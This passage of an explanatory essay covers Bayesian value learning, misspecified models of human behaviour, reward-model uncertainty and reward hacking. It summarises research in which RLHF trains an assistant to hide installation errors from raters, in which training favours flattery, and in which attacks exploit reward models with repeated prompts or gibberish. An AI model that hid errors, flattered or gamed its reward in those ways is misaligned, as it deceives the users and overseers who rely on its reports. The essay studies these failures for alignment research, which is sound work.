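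Conversation may be an easier way to find missing values. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes an assistant that keeps a probability distribution over goals written in ordinary language and can revise the set of goals during the interaction. In three kinds of text-based task, the assistant matched people's preferences better than baselines that used only the context. Some of the evidence is limited because the human evaluations used shortened rubrics and profiles to save time and money.

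An agent of this kind can respond when someone first mentions beauty. The designers need a separate rule for how much probability to give the new goal, because Bayes' rule does not determine this for a goal that had none before. In Neth's example, a rule that gives each new goal 5% would leave the amount of beauty at 0 until more evidence arrived.

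## Wrong priors and wrong models of human behaviour

Even if an agent's hypotheses include the true utility function, the agent still has to identify it from what people do and say. This requires assumptions about how people's words and actions relate to their values. Researchers study this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where the goal is to infer a person's reward function (a numerical score for states or actions) from their behaviour.

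### From choices to values

A Bayesian agent needs a prior over reward functions and an observation model. A common observation model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose better options exponentially more often. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a version in which a person with reward function R picks option c from a set C with probability

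P(c | R, C) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′)),

where the sum covers every option c′ in C. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and if β is large, they almost always choose the best option. The agent uses these probabilities to update its prior by Bayes' rule. Inverse reward design applies the same formula to a designer's choice of proxy.

Suppose a person chooses between two homes. Home A offers 3 units of happiness and 1 of beauty, and home B offers 2 of happiness and 3 of beauty. Under the first hypothesis, only happiness counts, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 2. Under the second, both count equally, so A is worth 4 and B is worth 5. With β = 1, the person picks B with probability 0.27 under the first hypothesis and 0.73 under the second. If an agent gives the second hypothesis a probability of 0.1 and then sees the person pick B, it raises that probability to (0.1 × 0.73) / (0.1 × 0.73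 + 0.9 × 0.27) = 0.23. Three independent choices of this kind would raise it from 0.1 to 0.69.

An agent that assumed β = 5 would go from 0.10 to 0.94 after a single choice. The same evidence can therefore leave an agent doubtful or nearly certain, depending on how reliable it assumes people are.

### Values and mistakes can explain the same behaviour

Someone who eats cake every evening may care more about cake than about health, or may care more about health but lack self-control. They may even detest cake and be so bad at pursuing their goals that they always do the opposite of what they want. All three explanations predict that they will eat cake again tomorrow.

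Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They divide behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of a person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One example is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the same behaviour.

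Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help. Asking the person doesn't remove the problem, because the answers are more behaviour that the agent has to explain. They also point out that people's judgements of their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

For a Bayesian agent, the consequence is permanent. If two pairs of planner and reward function predict the same behaviour, they give every observation the same probability, so

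P(p₁, R₁ | data) / P(p₂, R₂ | data) = P(p₁, R₁) / P(p₂, R₂).

An agent that starts out thinking weak will is twice as likely as love of cake will still think so after ten thousand evenings.

A natural response is to prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and reward function. They argue that three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

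- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and succeeds.
- The person wants to do anything else, and always fails.

Running a planner on its reward function produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. Each absurd explanation adds only a few instructions to that description. A reasonable explanation also has to specify the size of every bias and account for details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

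A preference for simplicity also fails to separate a reasonable explanation of a person's behaviour from one in which the person wants the opposite and chooses actions that work against those wants. This is because the second explanation needs only two extra minus signs.

Averaging over these explanations gives little protection. Suppose the agent gives 50% to "people want to do whatever they do", 43% to its opposite, 4% to a reasonable reward function R and 3% to −R. The opposites largely cancel, leaving a net weight of 7% on what people already do and 1% on R. If the rewards have similar ranges, the agent will mostly copy people's present behaviour, including their mistakes. If R had 3% and −R had 4%, the net 1% would favour −R instead.

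Part of this argument is informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. They also conjecture that reasonable explanations are complex, citing evidence that people disagree, within and across cultures, about what is rational.

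People nevertheless judge one another's values all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong's procedure for constructing a utility function relies on these normative assumptions. Someone has to give these assumptions to the agent, because it cannot derive them from behaviour.

### When more evidence makes the agent more wrong

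Designers usually supply such assumptions by fixing the observation model in advance. How well the agent can then tell people's values from their mistakes depends on how accurately the model describes their behaviour.

Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but the shopper never notices it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

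Suppose the robot thinks the shopper is equally likely to prefer the flashy pack or the cheap one. In either case, the preferred pack is worth 2 to the shopper and the other is worth 1, and β is 1. Each purchase of the flashy pack then multiplies the odds that the shopper prefers it by e, or about 2.7. After ten purchases, those odds are about 22,000 to 1, even if the shopper would prefer the cheap pack. A robot that knew the shopper saw only the flashy pack would have kept its even odds.

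Freedman and colleagues tested errors of this kind in four simulated grid worlds with lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route they could think of, and the robot inferred the reward from that demonstration, using a wrong list of the routes the person had considered. The robot's prior included the true reward function. The researchers measured regret as the reward lost compared with a robot that had the right list. They ran 24 trials for each type of error.

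The median regret was zero for every type, because the wrong list often did not change what the robot did. Mean regret was much higher for one type, at 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7. In this type, the person had not considered the best route, and each list contained routes missing from the other. In the worst cases, the person demonstrated the worst route on the robot's list, and the robot concluded that the person liked long routes and lava, although the person disliked both.

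When the robot's list included all the person's routes plus the best one, which the person had missed, mean regret was only 0.23. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest making robots' lists longer rather than shorter. This makes the worst errors less likely, but the robot's list in the peanut example was also too long. They add that when the person makes a choice that isn't on the robot's list, the robot at least has a warning and should fall back on some safe behaviour.

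Some errors cancel out on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the person would give the same demonstration from either list and the two lists are just as likely to occur with their roles swapped, because every harmful error then has an equally likely counterpart that helps by the same amount. Human biases need not have this symmetry. In a separate test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a route that stopped elsewhere would have avoided the lava, and the resulting regret was 0.67.

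*Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that know which bias a simulated person has with robots that always assume Boltzmann rationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than the differences between biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see a distant one. A robot that assumes they considered both concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

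### How small an error can be

These experiments used fairly large errors. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors the standard observation models tolerate, given unlimited data. If the agent only needs to know the best policy, meaning the best complete rule for acting, the Boltzmann model tolerates any behaviour in which the best actions are the most likely and every action has some chance of being chosen. The short-sighted walker violates this condition. If the agent also needs to rank all other policies correctly, the model tolerates only a wrong value of β. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error.

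A wrong β is harmless here because, as in inverse reward design, it changes the size of the learned reward but leaves the ranking of policies the same. The size does matter when an agent compares several hypotheses in a common unit. A wrong β also distorts how fast the agent becomes confident, as the choice of homes showed.

These results classify two reward functions only as equivalent or not, but Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between them in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies alike, and 1 if one is the negative of the other. They prove that under any observation model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, including Boltzmann rationality, two reward functions can be almost as far apart as possible and still produce almost identical behaviour.

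Suppose one person slightly prefers tea to coffee and picks tea 50.1% of the time, while another slightly prefers coffee and picks tea 49.9% of the time. An agent that misjudges the frequency by 0.2 percentage points can get the preference backwards. This error may do little harm, because the distance does not measure how much is at stake. But the theorem also holds when all reward functions have the same overall size, since most of that size can come from terms that do not affect which policy is better.

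Their discounting result is harder to dismiss as a matter of tiny preferences. Suppose an agent assumes that people value a reward one step later at 91% of its present value, when the right figure is 90%. A reward function might give 91 points for entering a room and subtract 100 for leaving it on the next step. At 91%, these amounts cancel, so the agent can't use people's behaviour to rule them out. At 90%, each visit is worth one point. Multiplying both amounts by a million makes each visit worth a million points, which could outweigh everything else. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5, where the two reward functions are nearly unrelated. The same holds for any error about how actions change the world.

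A defender of Bayesian inference can reply that a sensible prior would give almost no weight to huge penalties for leaving rooms. The theorems consider the worst case over all reward functions, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of functions the agent considers might avoid some of these results. This defence works only if the restricted set contains the true reward, so it again depends on the prior.

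Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also show that small biases can cause arbitrarily large errors, but they identify assumptions under which the reward error grows only in proportion to the error in the observation model. Skalse and Abate object that this analysis requires a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems lack. Many of the results also assume that the fit worsens sharply enough in every direction away from that function, and Hong and Bhatia do not show that this is typical.

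In another favourable result, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a reward function close to the true one explains the person's behaviour, the learned reward carries over to new environments about as well as that function does. This covers a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal or noisier than the agent assumes, but not one like the peanut shopper, whose behaviour fits a very different reward function.

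### Raters who see only part of what happened

Chatbots learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and developers use the Boltzmann formula to fit a reward model to their choices, then train the chatbot to produce outputs with high predicted reward. Standard analyses assume that raters see everything that matters. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study raters who see only part of it, such as a log file. Each rater forms a belief about what happened and prefers the log that seems better on average under that belief.

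In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the assistant may have skipped it, or it may have tried to install it, failed and hidden the errors. If the rater underestimates the chance that errors were hidden, RLHF trains the assistant to hide them, even with unlimited comparison data.

Lang and colleagues prove a result for cases where what happens fully determines what the rater sees. If the policy that looks best to raters is not the best, and the best policy does not look best to them, then the policy that looks best must have at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the policy by more on average than they would overestimate the best policy. In overjustification, the policy gives up real value to keep raters from underestimating it. For example, an assistant overjustifies when it fills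 the log with details the user doesn't want, only to prove that an installation worked.

Lang and colleagues also tested a version of RLHF that was given what the simulated rater would believe after seeing each log. It found the best policy in three of four settings, while standard RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that setting fitted several different sets of values.

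This ambiguity can remain even with a perfect observation model. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Suppose the rater considers the two cases equally likely and their choices imply an average value of 5. Both cases could be worth 5, or an installation with hidden errors could be worth −95 and one without could be worth 105, or the reverse. If the reverse is true, the assistant has a strong reason to hide errors. No amount of feedback on these logs can distinguish the three possibilities, so the assistant's conclusion again depends on its prior.

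When there is no such ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error about the rater's beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred values. This condition is hard to meet in practice because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex system.

Raters can mislead the agent even when they see everything. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable an answer is and s is some other feature that raters happened to reward. If α is 0.6, a careful answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.2 scores 0.62, while a flattering answer with q = 0.6 and s = 1 scores 0.76, so training favours flattery. The paper also gives an example in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate, even though the reward looked predictive during training.

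### A broad prior is not a neutral one

Designers who don't trust their prior can spread its probability widely across hypotheses. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* considers the defence that a prior is good enough if it gives no plausible hypothesis too little weight. But how widely a prior spreads its probability depends on how the designers describe the hypotheses.

A variant of Neth's example can show this. Utility is now x + wy, where x is happiness, y is beauty, and the weight w is between 0.01 and 1. As before, 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, x and y both start at 3, and the agent maximises expected utility. One designer spreads probability evenly over w. Another thinks in orders of magnitude and spreads it evenly over the logarithm of w. A third asks how many units of beauty are worth one unit of happiness, and spreads it evenly over the answers from 1 to 100. All three consider the same values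 of w, and none favours any answer to their own question.

| Quantity with an even prior | Average weight of beauty | Happiness chosen | Beauty chosen | True utility if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of beauty | 0.505 | 3.73 | 2.75 | 6.48 |
| Logarithm of that weight | 0.215 | 4.04 | 1.82 | 5.86 |
| Units of beauty per unit of happiness | 0.047 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

If happiness and beauty count equally, doing nothing is worth 6. The first agent improves on this, the second makes people slightly worse off, and the third removes all beauty. The third designer's prior gives only a 1% probability to beauty counting at least half as much as happiness, even though the prior looks broad.

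Given a correct observation model and enough informative choices, all three agents would come to agree, except where the hypotheses predict the same behaviour. The third agent may have removed all beauty by then.

### What the remedies need

One remedy is to learn the observation model as well as the values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review attempts to do this. Some researchers build known biases into the model, such as impatience or dislike of risk, and tests confirm that a more accurate model reduces the error in the inferred reward. Others learn the model from data. Shah and colleagues learned it in a separate step from the reward, but found significant practical difficulties. This approach needs information from outside the behaviour to avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, such as tasks in which the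 designers already know what people want, or an assumption that people are close to rational.

People's behaviour also changes as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modelling human error assume a person follows the same policy throughout. It studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning, whose early mistakes would otherwise look like preferences.

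An agent can use one kind of feedback to correct errors in another if the two have different weaknesses. *MAVRL* (2026) learns from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and decisions to stop the agent. Each kind needs its own observation model, which can also be wrong. The paper's robustness tests include a case where people's comparisons are almost random (β = 0.01) but the model assumes β = 5.

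If different kinds of feedback share a weakness, combining them makes the agent overconfident. A shopper may buy a pack and review it favourably because they didn't notice the cheap peanuts, so an agent that treats the purchase and the review as independent counts one mistake twice. Showing the shopper both packs and asking which is better avoids the mistake. But an agent that has already misread ten purchases would need about 22 such answers, on average, to return to even odds, because a shopper with β = 1 sometimes picks the wrong pack.

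The agent can also flatten the likelihood by raising it to a power below 1, as Grünwald and van Ommen did with their curves. It then becomes confident more slowly, but the evidence still favours the same hypothesis. With a power of 0.4, ten purchases of the flashy peanuts give odds of 55 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1, and after 25 purchases the odds reach 22,000 to 1.

The designers could keep the agent uncertain by lowering the power as purchases accumulate. If they set the power to 1 divided by the number of purchases, the odds stay at 2.7 to 1 however many purchases the agent sees. The same rule would limit what the agent learns from a shopper who did compare both packs. To choose the right power, the designers therefore need some idea of how wrong the observation model is, which they cannot learn from the purchases alone.

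## Whether computed uncertainty is reliable far from the data

Even an agent with a sensible prior, a hypothesis class that contains the truth and an accurate observation model has to compute its posterior. Bayes' rule requires it to weigh every hypothesis in the class, and there are far too many if each hypothesis is a setting of a neural network's weights. A network with only 100 weights, each limited to two values, has about 10³⁰ settings, and reward models trained on human comparisons can have billions of weights. Real systems therefore approximate the posterior, and errors in the approximation can make the agent too cautious or not cautious enough.

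### Approximating the posterior

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score with no measure of uncertainty (*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, 2026), so developers have to add one. They want to measure the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, called epistemic uncertainty, and not the uncertainty that comes from noise in people's judgements. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares uncertainty estimates for reward models and describes several of the common methods.

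An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same task from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. The agent uses the average of their scores as its estimate and the standard deviation as its uncertainty. To save computation, developers often train several small "heads" instead of whole models. The heads all score the same language model's internal representation of a response.

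Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the standard deviation of an ensemble's scores can overstate disagreement. If one model scores two responses 1 and 2, and another scores them 101 and 102, they agree about which is better and by how much, but their scores for each response have a standard deviation of about 71. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* therefore include a penalty that keeps scores centred on zero. Real disagreement can remain after such a correction. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on a shared base and found that they also differed substantially on how much better the preferred response was.

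Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, normally only during training. If developers leave it on afterwards, each pass through the network gives a slightly different score, and the agent can use the spread as its uncertainty. This requires only one trained network, but all the versions dropout creates come from the same training run.

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centered on the best-fitting weights. The distribution is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights would fit the data much worse, and wide in directions where it would make little difference. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applied this to reward models used to pick the best of several responses. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes a version for fine-tuned language models that treats the network as linear near its trained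 weights. The approximation leaves out any very different weights that fit the data equally well.

Posterior sampling moves randomly through the possible weights, visiting each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Each setting of the weights it visits gives a complete network, and the spread of these networks' scores is the uncertainty. With enough time this approaches the exact answer, but each step takes a lot of computation, so researchers mostly run it on smaller networks.

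### Where the prior takes over

Any of these methods can work well on familiar responses and badly on the ones an optimiser finds. *AISC team report* argues that the best actions usually lie outside the region where designers have data about true utility. Outside that region, the agent relies heavily on its prior information about how reliable the proxy is. It may also have no dependable way to update its beliefs about values after deployment.

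The Laplace approximation shows how this happens. In the simplest version in *RewardUQ*, a reward is a weighted sum of a response's features z, and each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The uncertainty of a score is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum covers all the training comparisons, where z⁺ is the features of the preferred response and z⁻ is those of the rejected one. Suppose the two responses in each comparison differ in only one feature, by one unit. If n comparisons tested a feature, each unit of it adds an uncertainty of 1/√(n + λ). The table shows this for two priors.

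| Comparisons that tested the feature | Uncertainty with λ = 1 | Uncertainty with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

The choice of λ hardly affects the uncertainty about a feature that people have compared hundreds of times, but it changes the uncertainty tenfold for a feature that nobody has compared. There are no comparisons of that feature to show which estimate is right. The robot in Lavaland had the same problem, because its training map had no lava.

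The formula also depends only on a response's features, so a response that is strange in a way the features don't capture gets the same uncertainty as an ordinary one.

*AISC team report* describes the result as a second level of Goodhart's law. The agent maximises the expected utility it computes from an approximate posterior, which is a proxy for the expected utility it would compute from an ideal one. It could put a further distribution over its possible errors, but that distribution would be approximate too. The contributors hope that Bayesian reasoning at the first level at least narrows the gap. They doubt that more levels would help, because the first posterior should already contain everything the agent knows about its own errors.

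### Calibration against Bayesian learning

An agent could instead check its estimates against results. Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart, the disappointment that comes from selecting on a noisy proxy. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* because its truth depends on what counts as predictable disappointment. Under its own prior, a Bayesian agent never expects to be disappointed. Demski thinks it is reasonable to require calibration too, which Bayesian updating does not guarantee.

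A calibrated learner corrects systematic errors in the long run. If options it valued at 10 have been worth 7 on average over a long record, it lowers its estimates for such options. A Bayesian agent can go on valuing them at 10 if none of its hypotheses allows for the bias. Calibrated learning does not have to be Bayesian. Demski gives the example of logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that has good calibration properties but had no satisfying Bayesian treatment when he wrote.

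However, calibration depends on past data, which includes few extreme values. Demski notes that calibrated learning guarantees only that estimates become accurate eventually, or at some rate, so extreme values remain a concern.

Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, can hide this problem. It groups predictions by their stated probability, finds the gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 9,990 responses correct probabilities of being good, all below 99%. It gives ten others a probability of 99%, but only 9% of such responses are good. The calibration error is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, which looks excellent. But an agent that picks the response with the highest stated probability of being good will choose one of those ten.

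Conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into prediction ranges, has a similar limit, because its guarantee applies only to new responses from the same source as the data used to set the ranges. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use it to give less weight to unreliable scores during training. Suppose developers take 99 responses with known rewards, work out how generous each predicted range must be to include the reward, and use the 90th smallest of these figures for new responses. If a new response comes from the same source as the 99, the figure it needs is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so its range will include its reward at least 90% of the time.

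That guarantee does not cover responses that an optimiser picks for their scores, since these no longer come from the same source. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a language model in training inevitably produces responses outside the reward model's training distribution. Their theorem still covers ordinary responses, but it cannot show that the ranges stay accurate as training continues.

### Early tests on unfamiliar data

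Researchers first studied these weaknesses mainly in networks that classify images. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested several methods of estimating uncertainty in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), using data that moved further and further from the training set, such as increasingly distorted images. Calibration generally got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on ordinary data did not guarantee good calibration on shifted data. Ensembles performed best overall on shifted data, even with only a few members.

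Approximating the posterior more closely does not necessarily help. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) used a computationally intensive form of posterior sampling that comes close to exact updating. On some kinds of corrupted images, the Bayesian average was less accurate than a single network with the best-fitting weights.

The proposed explanation concerns inputs that never vary in training. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, which is encoded as zero. The weights attached to them are therefore always multiplied by zero, and the data provide no information about those weights. Under exact updating, they keep their prior distribution, so each sampled network has random weights there. Training a single network with a penalty on large weights sets them to zero instead.

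When noise brightens the corner pixels, the single network's output is unaffected, but each sampled network's output gains a different random error. Averaging may not cancel these errors, because later layers transform them nonlinearly. The same problem arises with any weighted sum of inputs that is constant across the training data. Izmailov and colleagues improved the results with a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training data hardly vary. This prior suits the corner pixels, where the added brightness is noise, but it would be a mistake if the unfamiliar input were important.

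### Ensembles whose members share an error

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because every model in an ensemble could make the same kind of mistake. Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning.

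Disagreement misses such mistakes because an error that all the models share moves their scores together. Suppose each model's score is the true utility plus a shared error with a standard deviation of 2 and an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The models' scores then differ by a standard deviation of only about 1. With five models, the error in the average score has a variance of 4 + 1/5 = 4.2, or a standard deviation of about 2.05. With 100 models, that standard deviation is still about 2.00, and the disagreement is still about 1.

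If the errors of n models have equal variance and a positive correlation ρ between each pair, averaging the models reduces the error as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models would. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n is.

Recent measurements on language model judges suggest that the correlations are large. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. An agent that measured its uncertainty by how much the judges disagreed would have been confident on any of these items where all nine gave the same wrong answer.

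*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when their vote was unanimous. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Ensembles that vary only the seed are the easiest to make, but they probably share more errors than ensembles of different models.

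*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in rough numerical estimates, where 30 estimates from different models were worth only about 1.65 independent ones. Similar training text could explain this, but so could mistakes in the answer key, which would make the models look wrong together. None of these three studies trained a system to exploit the shared errors, so they show how many errors a panel can miss before anyone searches for them.

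### Does uncertainty mark the overrated responses?

Current uncertainty estimates can look good on data fairly close to what developers train on. *RewardUQ* tuned four methods on about 62,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a separate benchmark of preference pairs. For the two model sizes it examined more closely, calibration error was below 0.1 for the predictions and below 0.01 for the confidence bounds. No method was best throughout. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most, and larger models tended to be more overconfident.

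The study did not use the reward models to train anything, so its results do not show what happens when a system searches for high scores. The ranking of methods may also depend on the test. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared common tests on image data and found that an uncertainty estimate that did well on one could do badly on another.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested the estimates much further from the data. They used a large reward model as the "gold" standard of quality and trained two smaller ones on its preferences, with different random seeds. They then compared the small models' disagreement with the gold score. On ordinary responses, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was almost no guide to quality. On responses from a language model trained to make the small models disagree, it was −0.70, so greater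 disagreement went with lower quality.

The first small model gave similar scores to both sets of responses, so its scores alone did not reveal the bad ones, but comparing them with the second model's scores did. This is good evidence that strong disagreement between models can expose overrated responses.

The evidence is weaker than −0.70 suggests, for two reasons. First, the main method measures disagreement as the first model's score minus a multiple of the second's, so a high value also means the second model rated the response badly. Second, the attacking model searched for disagreement, so it found errors that the two models did not share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss bad responses that all the reward models overrate.

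They ran the same kind of attack on three leading reward models, using another reward model for comparison. Human judges confirmed that the attacks had worked in 79% to 100% of the examples they checked. One reward model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. When they added such examples to the training data of their own reward models, the attacks stopped working after two rounds. The search could no longer find disagreements of this kind, but errors that the reward models shared could have survived both rounds.

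Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a measure of how unfamiliar a response is. They trained a small network on a language model's answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, to predict the reward model's internal features for each answer. They used the network's prediction error as the uncertainty, because a large error means the response is probably unlike the answers the network was trained on.

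They then had the language model write up to 512 answers to each problem and selected one answer by each of three methods. The test problems came from GSM8K, from the harder maths set MATH-500 and from BigBench-Hard, which goes beyond maths. The table gives the share of selected answers that were correct when there were 512 to choose from.

| How the answer was selected | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
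|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward score | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Lowest uncertainty | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Highest reward score minus uncertainty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, when answers were selected by reward alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell as the number of candidate answers grew. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward kept accuracy at 81.1%. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

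The results on BigBench-Hard are harder to interpret. The uncertainty estimates still helped identify better answers far from the training data, since ignoring the reward score and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. But the penalty based on them was too small to offset the reward model's errors, so including the score halved the accuracy. An agent with an accurate posterior would have recognised that the score was worthless or misleading on these problems and discounted it.

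A response can also be unfamiliar without being overrated. Yu and colleagues think the signal probably caught the long answer because it lacked the required format for the final result. Familiar formatting goes with correct answers in these tasks, but an unusual answer can also be unusually good. Their theorem rules this out through the prior assumption that true reward depends only on features for which the proxy is accurate, so an unfamiliar feature can't make a response better.

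The design of the signal also mattered. Networks that predicted the reward model's features more accurately tended to prevent reward hacking less well, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well. When the researchers used features from a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy with 512 answers never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for their own method. A designer could not have chosen between these versions from their fit to the training data alone.

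Some of the evidence is more favourable. *POETS* (2026) reports that its ensemble's variance was well calibrated against the actual squared error in molecule design, where an oracle supplies the true score. Process reward models estimate from a partly finished solution how likely a language model is to reach the right answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that these models overestimate success, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. Its calibration method brought the average error close to zero across different models and datasets, while the standard methods did poorly on unfamiliar competition problems.

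*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates two sources of such errors: the reward model may misjudge the language model that produced its training data, or a different language model may have to finish the solution. Suppose a strong model succeeds from a given point 80% of the time and a weak one 50% of the time. A reward model that has learned the strong model's success rate perfectly would still overestimate the weak model's by 30 percentage points. The members of an ensemble trained on the strong model's results would agree on 80%, so the computed uncertainty would be almost zero.

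Researchers can detect this error by letting the weak model finish many solutions and counting how often it is right, since maths problems have answers that anyone can check. An agent that is uncertain about human values cannot make such a count for outcomes that people have never experienced.

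## Why hard search finds the errors in the agent's uncertainty

An agent that picks the option with the highest computed expected utility tends to pick one whose utility its posterior overestimates. This is the optimizer's curse again, but here the errors are in the agent's own correction for a noisy proxy.

In the earlier example of that correction, true utility and noise each had a variance of 1, so the agent was right to halve every score. Suppose the agent still believes this, but the noise really has a variance of 4. An option that scores u is then worth u/5 on average, but the agent values it at u/2. It overestimates the option by 0.3u on average, and this error is largest for the option it picks, because that option has the highest score.

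The table shows the average results for this agent and for one that trusts a faulty sensor.

| Options searched | Wrong variance: expects | Wrong variance: gets | Faulty sensor: expects | Faulty sensor: gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 12 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 31 | 0.4 |

With the wrong variance, more search still raises true utility, but the disappointment grows from 1.0 to 3.3. After searching a million options, the agent would give up a familiar option worth 3 for one worth 2.2.

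The agent might notice that its scores have a variance of 5, when it expected 2. But it can't tell from the scores alone whether the extra variance comes from noise or from true utility. If it trusts its estimate of the noise variance, it will conclude that the options differ more in true utility than it thought, and value each at 0.8 times its score. It would then expect a utility of 8.7 from the best of a million options and still get 2.2.

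The faulty sensor from the earlier example malfunctions on 1 option in 100, but this agent thinks it always works. Among 10 options there is usually no malfunction, so the agent does well. Among 1,000, the sensor malfunctions on about ten, and one of those almost always gets the top score. With errors this heavy-tailed, more search makes the result worse. An agent that knew about the malfunctions and searched a million options would pick one scoring about 3.5 and get a true value of about 2.5.

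### Discounting for the number of options

Particle physicists who look for a signal in many places expect some large fluctuations by chance, and they correct for this "look-elsewhere effect". An agent with approximate probabilities could make a similar correction. Suppose its computed values have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s and no known bias. It will typically overrate about one option in 40 by more than 2s, and about one in 200,000 by more than 4.4s. If the options are about equally good, the agent will probably pick one of those it overrates most. It could therefore subtract 2s from each value when it compares 40 options, and 4.4s when it compares 200,000.

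Subtracting 2s from each value changes the choice only when some values are less certain than others. Suppose the agent values one option at 5 with an s of 0.5 and another at 6 with an s of 2. After the subtraction, it values them at 4 and 2, so it prefers the first.

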